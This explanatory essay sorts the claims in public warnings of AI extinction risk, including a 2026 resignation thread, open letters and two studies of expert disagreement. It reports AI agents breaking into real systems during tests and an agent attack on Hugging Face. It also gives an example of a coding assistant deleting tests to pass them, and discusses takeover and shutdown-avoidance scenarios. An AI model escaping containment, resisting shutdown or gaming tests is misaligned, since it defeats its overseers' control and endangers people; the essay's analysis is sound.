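# Distinct claims in warnings of AI extinction risk: capabilities, containment and governance

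## What a warning of AI extinction asserts

A warning of AI extinction is a public statement that artificial intelligence could cause the death of all humans. The idea predates the technology. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity, according to the CBS News report *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, in the Los Angeles Times, dates the original debates about superhuman AI to online forums of the 1990s. More recently, researchers and executives at the companies that build AI have also issued such warnings. The warnings usually combine four claims: that AI will soon surpass people, that AI systems already act outside the limits people set for them, that companies and governments lack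 the means to respond, and that everyone could die as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept some without accepting the rest.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, published the most widely read of these warnings in seven posts on X, announcing that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. That evening, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

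### Coxon's thread

In the opening post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that neither company is acting responsibly: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling ..." He is accusing the companies and also forecasting that self-improving superintelligence is within reach. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task, such as a single system that out-thinks the best mathematicians, programmers and negotiators at their own work. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it excels at only one task. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. For instance, a model might devise a better training method for its successor, which might then do the same for the next model.

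The charge is that the companies are hurrying towards superintelligence at other people's risk. Either the forecast or the charge can be right without the other. If superintelligence is fifty years away, the companies may still be racing, but they are not yet betting everyone's lives. If it is two years away and the companies are taking every precaution anyone can think of, the forecast still holds but the charge looks unfair.

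Coxon's next post is almost entirely a forecast. He wrote that there will soon be superhuman systems able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", and that progress is not slowing. These claims are about ability. A system that can acquire power will not necessarily try to, and the post doesn't explain why one would.

Coxon next wrote the sentence that most newspapers quoted, that the "people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), which gives the post in full, takes the deadline to be 2030. The sentence is testimony, meaning that it reports what people believe rather than the evidence for their belief. Similarly, a journalist who writes that the geologists on an island fear an eruption is reporting testimony,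 and the evidence would be the seismometer readings. The word "could" also leaves the probability open, because someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two can both say it sincerely.

The sentence has held up fairly well as testimony. Zeteo collected replies from other insiders, including Anna Wang of Anthropic and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Wang called the view common among her peers, and Turner said many researchers at DeepMind believed they were building something that could kill everyone. The belief was not much of a secret either. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave a 5 to 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, depending on the question's wording, and the average was between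 15 and 20%.

It is less clear how widely the belief is shared. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that many employees of the leading companies share Coxon's views, but he is not sure that they are a majority. However, Coxon himself wrote in his fourth post that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake for civilisation.

He also insisted that the fear is "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He told Axios that he had left before any of his shares vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, which lends his account some support (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Axios, 2026). However, paddo observes that he spent only a short part of the three years at Anthropic, which limits how much he can have heard there. These details help in judging whether the fear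 is real and how many people share it. Whether it is justified is a separate question, and how much insiders' beliefs count as evidence depends on what they have seen.

The same post ends with the claim that no other human activity poses this level of danger. This ranking is a stronger statement than most of the public letters since 2023 have made.

The rest of the thread is about who decides. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. In the fifth post, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* translates into Croatian, he calls entering this race a hubristic gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's chat software. He argued that anyone who wants to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily certain that no better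 path exists. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. For example, a coding assistant asked to make a faulty program pass its tests is not aligned in that respect if it deletes the tests instead of repairing the program.

Coxon was asking for a burden of proof. Engineers in other dangerous industries meet such a burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For example, an AI developer might argue that a model cannot leave its test network because the machines have no outside connection, and include the results of attempts to break out as evidence.

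In the sixth post he discussed remedies. Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* quotes him as optimistic about coordination, because "warning shots" such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies easier to reach. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. In the last post he asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

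### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger replied to Coxon's post about what AI developers believe with "Jacob is correct here", adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He was confirming the testimony about developers' beliefs, but not obviously the charge that neither company is acting responsibly. His later sentence that Anthropic "is trying its best" suggests he disagrees with that charge.

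Hubinger then gave his own forecast: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that week that researchers routinely exchange such estimates. The estimates often come without a date or a definition of the outcome, so two researchers may both say 10% when one means the death of everybody by 2036 and the other means any permanent loss of control this century. Hubinger's figure is better specified than most because it has both an outcome and a period.

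Some news reports still changed the estimate. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article puts the 10% chance within "this decade", less than half the original period. CBS News reported a greater than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans, which, read literally, is the probability that this is possible rather than that it will happen.

Hubinger soon added that the risk from current models is low and that he worries about a superintelligence arising through recursive self-improvement, which he said is happening faster than Anthropic had expected. His 10% estimate therefore includes a forecast about capability. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely before 2036 has a reason to give a lower number, even if they agree with him on everything else. Many reports left out Hubinger's clarification, but Caras y Caretas' *Investigador de Anthropic renunció porque la IA "podría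 matarnos a todos"* includes it, as does Life.hu's *Az AI nem csak a munkánkat veheti el, kicsúszhat a kezeink közül* (2026), which draws on the BBC.

He did not say whether the figure assumes that development continues at its present speed. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, gave CBS News a conditional forecast that week, meaning a probability that holds only if a stated condition is met. He said that if the world allows a "completely unfettered race" to build superintelligent robots, the chance of losing control in the next few decades is well above 50%. Someone who expects governments to step in can accept Tegmark's number and still be fairly hopeful.

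Hubinger's last point was that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that Anthropic is not clearly on track to get one. In technical terms, this means nobody at the company knows a method that would keep such a system to human intentions. The point also concerns the institution, because a company that says this is still building more capable models. Paraphrases again changed the claim. Life.hu wrote that Anthropic has no plan that would *guarantee* safe alignment, which is much easier to concede. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, made the claim stronger by dropping the word "clearly" and writing that the company is not on a path to finding a plan.

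Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who also does safety research at Anthropic, wrote that developers have methods that nudge models towards better behaviour but none that robustly aligns them. Insofar as there is a plan, he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. Whether that counts as a plan depends partly on how the word is defined, but it relies on recursive self-improvement, the process that worries Hubinger.

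### Four kinds of claim

The two texts contain four kinds of claim about the world, besides the testimony.

A capability claim is about what AI systems can do or will be able to do, and by when. Coxon's "hack anything" is an example. Researchers often measure capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% success completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

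A containment claim says that AI systems act, or will act, outside the limits people set and that people cannot reliably hold them to those limits. Most of the present-day evidence concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. When an agent breaks out of a test, it is hard to judge how much this reveals about later systems. The likelihood ratio is a way to measure this. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If a break-out is twice as probable in a world where control will eventually fail as in a world where it will hold, the ratio is 2. Odds of 1 to 9 on eventual failure then become 2 to 9, which raises the probability of failure from 10% to about 18%.

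A governance claim is that companies, governments or laws fall short of what the risk requires. Examples are "Neither company is acting responsibly" and Coxon's complaint that a private firm is making the decision.

An outcome claim is about what would follow from a loss of control, up to the death of all humans. Warnings are loosest here, because several different disasters share the word "doom":

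- Extinction is the death of all humans. A pandemic that left ten thousand survivors would be a horror without precedent and would still not be extinction.
- Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its future, whether or not people survive. People might live in comfort while AI systems ran the economy and the armies, with no vote or strike able to change anything.
- An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, including by disempowerment. A worldwide dictatorship that could never end would count.
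- An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes, so that humans can no longer stop them. Systems that controlled enough weapons and data centres to defeat any attempt at a shutdown would have taken over, even if they then left people alone.

Prominent warnings shift between these claims without marking the change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several from November 2026. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra, of the research nonprofit METR, expected the systems that emerge from a cycle of self-improvement to be able to overpower human civilisation in a conflict. Christiano's disaster is not extinction, and Cotra's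 statement is about the ability to take over, which leaves open what a victorious system would do with the survivors.

Any of the four claims can be true while another is false. For example, containment can fail even when a program has little capability. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that spread across the early internet far faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. The program had essentially no intelligence. Peter Hall describes a newer case in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The company first attributed this more to operations than to alignment. After finding a fourth incident in September, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning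 and recklessness. Both explanations can be right, but leaving a test connected to the internet can let out weak programs as well as strong ones.

A system can also be highly capable without escaping human control. Go programs have beaten the best human players since 2016, and they only choose moves. A more general system could run on a machine with no outside connection, with staff who read every answer before acting on it. People dispute whether this arrangement would contain a superintelligence, but it involves no contradiction, so capability does not logically entail escape.

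Governance can fail even if containment succeeds. On the day of Coxon's resignation, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told his readers that the companies cannot control even today's AI. If they did manage it, he argued, superintelligent systems would obey a tiny handful of people, creating what CBS News quotes him as calling "the most intense concentration of power in human history". Conversely, a well-run company under strict laws could still lose control of its system.

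The claims are logically independent but related in practice. A more capable system is presumably harder to contain, so evidence for one claim can raise the probability of another.

### What the public statements since 2023 say

Open letters and petitions each make some of the same four claims. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a letter calling for a pause on the largest training runs. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, issued a one-sentence statement, which Salon (2023) prints in full. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, came from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI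 and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders.

| Statement | What it asserts | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Companies are in an out-of-control race to build systems that their makers cannot understand or reliably control (containment, governance) | A pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Any probability or date; it raises loss of control as a question |
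| Center for AI Safety sentence, May 2023 | AI carries a "risk of extinction" (outcome) | "A global priority" for reducing it, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | How it would happen, when, how likely it is, and who should do what |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Leading companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade; concerns range from lost jobs to extinction (governance, outcome) | A ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | Whether the companies will succeed, and how likely each harm is |
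| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI needs slower development to be safer (governance), in the account of the Los Angeles Times | A global slowdown, coordinated by the US government | The newspaper's one-sentence account gives no outcome, date or probability |

In October 2026 about 400 scientists called for an international oversight body, which is again a demand about governance.

Signing the 2023 sentence meant something different from signing the 2025 statement. Signatories in 2023 needed to believe only that the risk is above zero and worth reducing, and the head of a company building the technology could sign and carry on. The 2025 statement required them to accept that nobody should build superintelligence until others agree that it is safe. It would be a mistake to count the names on both as support for one proposition. Salon describes an early mistake of this kind, in which many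 media reports presented the 2023 sentence as experts now believing that AI could lead to extinction, when it is a statement about priorities.

Coxon's ranking of AI above every other human activity goes beyond that sentence, which sets AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

### What supporters and critics took them to be saying

Supporters did not all endorse the same thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has argued for years that superintelligence would kill everyone, proclaimed the date "Coxon Day". For him, the news was that the public had finally listened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). His colleague Rob Bensinger made a claim about containment, telling the newspaper that developers know what data goes into their models but have very little ability to understand or control the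 models' goals.

Others backed the warning but did not commit to extinction specifically. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which describes disempowerment at least as well as extinction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction but found the pace terrifying. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

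Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, but not halting it. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban. paddo took this to show that the two men agree about the danger and differ over who should be in charge of it. That seems right but incomplete, because a slower pace and a ban also reflect different guesses about how soon the danger will arrive.

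Some critics took the warning mainly as a claim about capabilities and rejected it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected comprehensive human-level skill to take years, if not decades. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits addressed containment instead. He told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict what later systems will do. Lambert disputes the predicted outcome. He considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing and thinks the debate should focus on cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological risks.

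Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that nobody has said what the claim is. He writes risk as a product, R = H × E × V, where H is the hazard, E the value of what is exposed to it and V how vulnerable that is. The exposure is clearly every human life, but the hazard is "AI", a word he finds too imprecise. He also asks what outcome could be *similarly* bad to extinction. Permanent disempowerment is the usual answer, but Marks's post does not give it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects to the numbers themselves, because insiders have no framework for assigning them and know little about the fields the fatal event is supposed to come from.

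Other readers cared less about the forecast's content than about who made it. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from current employees more shocking than the resignation. His title treats Hubinger's sentence as close to a threat, because a company has announced that its product may kill everyone and is still making it. Cynics described in the Los Angeles Times drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the leading companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that would keep new competitors out. Both readings are about the companies' motives and conduct, and neither depends on whether superintelligence is close.

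Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, rejected much of Coxon's claim about capabilities but accepted the one about governance. He disagreed with Coxon about timing and thought Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon. He also called the thread a disconcerting and plausible first-hand view of dangerous thinking inside two leading laboratories.

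## How to separate the claims in a warning

Two people can reject the same warning for different reasons. One doubts that superintelligence is near, while the other expects it within five years but thinks its makers will be able to switch it off. Sorting the warning into claims about capability, containment, governance and outcomes shows which claims each person rejects. A reader also has to look at the reasons behind each claim to see what could change either person's mind.

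*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) develops a method for separating the claims in a warning. It treats an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises, which are the statements a speaker offers or takes for granted to support that opinion.

### The parts of an argument

Koçak and colleagues sort every premise into one of five types:

- A definitional premise fixes what a word covers, as in "an AI system is out of control if its operators cannot switch it off".
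- A factual premise describes how things are or have been, as in "AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026".
- A forecast describes how things will be, as in "AI systems will write nearly all software by 2030".
- A causal premise links one thing to another, as in "training a model to win at any price makes it more willing to cheat".
- An evaluative premise judges something good or bad, as in "no company should gamble with other people's lives".

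The type of claim matters because people settle each type differently. They can check a fact by collecting data and test many causal premises by experiment. They can't settle a forecast until events show whether it was right, although evidence can change it in the meantime. When a disagreement comes from using "control" in different senses, they need to explain what they each mean by it. They may have to bargain if they want different things.

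Three operators join the premises. Combination, written +, takes premises together. Implication, written ⇒, leads from premises to what follows from them. Valuation, written ^, attaches a value judgement to a statement about the world. Suppose someone argues that AI systems will soon hack better than any person, that a system which hacks better than its guards can get past them, and that this would be a disaster. In the notation, the argument is:

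((forecast + causal premise) ⇒ AI systems will be able to get past their guards) ^ that would be a disaster

Speakers rarely state every premise. In the interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied, 76% of conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. The researchers fill such gaps by assuming that the speaker means to be coherent and working out what the argument needs. Someone who says "AI will soon be smarter than us, so we will lose control of it" must also believe something like "less intelligent beings cannot control more intelligent ones". That premise looks less obvious once it is written down, because a board of directors can dismiss an engineer who is cleverer than any of its members. The example doesn't refute the premise, though, because the engineer is not vastly cleverer.

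Speakers stated about 95% of their forecasts and 91% of their factual premises outright. They left out about a third of their causal premises and roughly two in five of their definitions and value judgements. So people giving a warning nearly always state their prediction, but they are much more likely to leave out why one event would lead to another.

Two chains often conflict at several points, so the researchers also separate root disagreements from derivative ones. A derivative disagreement would disappear if the speakers settled some other disagreement. For example, two neighbours may argue about whether a bridge is sound and whether to close it. If an engineer's report would end both arguments, the disagreement about the bridge's condition is the root and the one about closing it is derivative.

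### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues compared what Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy said in long interviews on separate episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control superintelligence permanently.

LeCun argues that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that developers can manage them step by step. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, starting with systems as smart as a cat, so developers can add guardrails as they go. He compares this to turbojets, which engineers made safe over decades without first inventing a general theory of safety. He also expects many companies to be building AI at once, so that good systems can counter any that go rogue. He thinks everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks other AIs' attempts to manipulate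 them, much like a spam filter. He argues that people have found countermeasures to new technologies throughout history.

Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run. He compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. The language models that coded the interview added a premise he had left out, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. He also argued that formal proofs about software are never completely certain, that a system able to rewrite itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, and that an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

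The comparison produced seven disagreements, three of them roots. One is a forecast about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Another is causal, about whether good AI systems can make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third, which the models coded as factual, is whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody survives. The other four all depend on the forecast. They include the dispute between the turbojet and perpetual motion machine analogies, which seems central but would disappear if the two men agreed about the course of AI development. None of the seven is about values, since both men treat extinction as unacceptable.

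Some of the coding is open to challenge. LeCun's historical claim and Yampolskiy's remark about second chances could both be true, because people may have found countermeasures to every past technology and still be unable to recover from extinction. The two men disagree about whether the past is a good guide here, which is closer to a causal question than a factual one. Their conclusions also overlap more than the format suggests. An airline, for example, can manage the risk of a crash without being able to guarantee that it will never have one. Yampolskiy would presumably answer that a single crash is too many in this case, so his argument would depend mainly on recoverability.

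### What the experts disagree about

Koçak and colleagues applied the method to nearly 500 episodes of Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task independently. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source text and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then extracted the conclusions and their premises. This gave 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

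Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest, and counted a pair as a disagreement only if one person could not hold both views. They counted 7,526 pairs, or 82%, as disagreements. The researchers then compared the types of root disagreement with the types of premise in the same arguments.

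| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional (the remainder) | about 5% | about 4% |

Guests cited facts more than anything else, and the other side mostly did not dispute them. The two sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what. Each conclusion appears in many pairs, which can make the result look more certain than it is. The researchers allowed for this by resampling the conclusions 2,000 times, and causal disagreements still exceeded their expected share by 6 to 17 percentage points.

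The pattern was somewhat different for other risks. In arguments about jobs, nearly half of the roots were forecasts. In arguments about artificial companions, guests also disagreed about values and about what counts as a real relationship, but the sample was too small for this difference to be statistically reliable.

These percentages come from one podcast, and one host chose its guests. The interviews span eight years, and all of them took place before the break-outs of July 2026. Guests today might argue more about current facts, such as what caused those incidents.

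The models' coding is another weak point. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude identified the same conflict about 74% of the time but placed it at exactly the same premises only 60% of the time. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they compared the chains with summaries the models had written and did not check how the models had classified the disagreements. The broad ranking of the types of disagreement is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures.

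Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether any premise is true, so their results don't show whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right. They also acknowledge that their five types do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, told Fridman that arguments for existential risk are unfalsifiable and therefore not science, and another causal argument is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that.

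### Opponents who tried to change each other's minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Unlike speakers in separate interviews, the participants could answer each other. The study was run for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read, debated and made forecasts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

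Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. People living comfortably under AI rule would not count. Because of this definition, one concerned participant lowered their estimate after shifting some probability from catastrophe to takeover.

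The median estimate among sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Among concerned participants it fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates cited how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

Participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and developed a few of the most promising, with about an hour's work on each. Participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

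A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise the estimate to 29.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average back to the present one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

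By the study's measure, learning whether this event happens would be worth about 5% as much as learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. About half of the concerned participants found no question worth more than that.

One of the strongest cruxes for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, or by about 5%. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance. Sceptics could hardly have expected to move much, because anyone who gives more than a 10% chance to later holding an estimate above 1% must already hold one above 0.1%.

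Whether AI would speed up American economic growth before 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group. The groups broadly agreed about long-term capability, and both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. They differed about what would follow and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

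This fits the finding that people disagree more about forecasts and causes than about values, but it is less encouraging about how soon those disagreements will be settled. Koçak and colleagues describe the three roots of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy as researchable, but the Forecasting Research Institute's participants expected seven years of evidence on one of their best questions to close about a twentieth of the gap. Several surprising answers together might close more of it, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about that.

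The sceptics came from a larger forecasting tournament held in 2022, and some of its questions have since been resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI went on to make on four benchmarks, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July that year. These results are evidence that superforecasters judged AI capabilities poorly, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction, because participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was not correlated with their views on long-term risk.

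Failure to converge also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun asking AI models how the risk would change if capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected, as its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes. In principle, this separates a capability claim from an outcome claim. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a careful person's conditional answers can mislead. For example, someone might expect more danger in a world that passes strict AI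 laws, because alarming events would have prompted the laws, while still believing that the laws reduce the danger.

### Six questions for any sentence

A reader can do a simpler version of this work without software, by putting six questions to each sentence of a warning:

1. Who or what is it about? "AI" can mean a chatbot on sale today, an agent with access to a command line, or a system that nobody has built.
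2. Does it concern the present or the future? A sentence that does both needs splitting.
3. What conditions does it depend on? "If", "once" and "unless" mark some of them. Others go unstated, such as the assumption that no government slows development.
4. What outcome does it name, and by when? Experts cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) think a catastrophe involving AI has a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 but a 2% chance by 2050, so leaving out the date can change the number nearly sevenfold.
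5. What evidence does the speaker offer? It may be a test result, a trend, an argument or testimony. A probability alone is none of these. As *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* points out, anyone who heard an 80% forecast of aliens landing within ten years would ask to see the evidence.
6. What observation would count against it? The answer needs to be specific. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results asked whether a criterion about AI copying itself meant copies that restart one another or a system that breaks into secured computing clusters, which is far harder.

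This invented sentence contains all four kinds of claim: "Unaccountable companies will soon build an AI smarter than all of us, their systems already escape every attempt to contain them, and when this one escapes it will kill everyone."

The governance claim, that the companies answer to no one, is easy to miss because it is phrased as a description of them. It is about the present, and a single enforceable law that binds the companies would refute it as worded. The speaker probably means that they do not answer to anyone *enough*. Supporting that version requires a value judgment about how much accountability is enough, as well as facts about inspectors, penalties and who can order a shutdown.

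"Will soon build a mind smarter than all of us" is a capability claim about a future system. It needs a date in place of "soon" and a definition of "smarter", such as outperforming experts at nearly every cognitive task. It also assumes that development continues. Once the speaker gives a date, several years of heavy spending on AI with little progress on long, difficult tasks would count against the claim.

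The word "already" makes this part of the sentence a claim about containment and about systems that exist now. Incident reports can support it, but the word "every" makes it false if even one test environment has held. The claim that some agents have broken out of some environments would be much safer. Even then, it matters whether an agent defeated a barrier or staff had left the connection open.

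The claim about the outcome is conditional, but "when" adds a forecast that the future system will escape. The speaker uses "this one" to apply evidence about present agents to a much more capable successor, which requires a separate causal premise. The speaker also leaves out the premises that connect escape to everyone's death, namely that the system would have some reason to kill people, that it would have the means, and that nobody could stop it in time. The warning gives no date or evidence, and it is hard to name an observation that would count against the claim before an escape. However, researchers can test some of the missing premises separately, for example by studying which aims models pursue when their inputs indicate that nobody is watching.

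A more careful speaker might have said: "Unless governments slow development, companies will probably build AI by 2035 that outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task. Some of today's agents have broken out of test environments, and I expect their successors to have the same weaknesses. If one of these successors escaped, I think it would have the motive and the means to kill everyone, and no regulator has the power to step in beforehand." This version includes a date and a condition, and it makes clear which parts are opinion. It still gives no evidence for the motive, which the original sentence did not mention.

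## The claim that AI will soon surpass humans

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, sceptics and concerned participants agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. A warning that this will happen *soon* involves four further claims: that AI systems already match experts at some important work, that they are improving quickly, that they will improve even faster as they take over the research that produces their successors, and that this process will lead to superintelligence instead of levelling off below it.

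Someone can accept the first two of these and doubt the others, just as someone can agree that a girl is tall for her age and growing six centimetres a year without expecting her to reach three metres.

### What AI systems can do now

METR publishes the best-known independent measurements of time horizons, using a large set of mostly software tasks. Its headline figure is for a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026) updated the results for publicly available models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

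Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement, but a program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. A manager who gave a model an employee's assignments for the week would therefore often be disappointed. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

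OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work support the same conclusion. They are self-reported, but they concern real assignments. OpenAI estimated in the November edition of *Research acceleration* that agents complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore probably no more than about three hours on this work, compared with roughly forty hours on METR's tasks.

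In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates the length of task that AI agents complete 80% of the time. His estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give figures 33 and 41 times as long.

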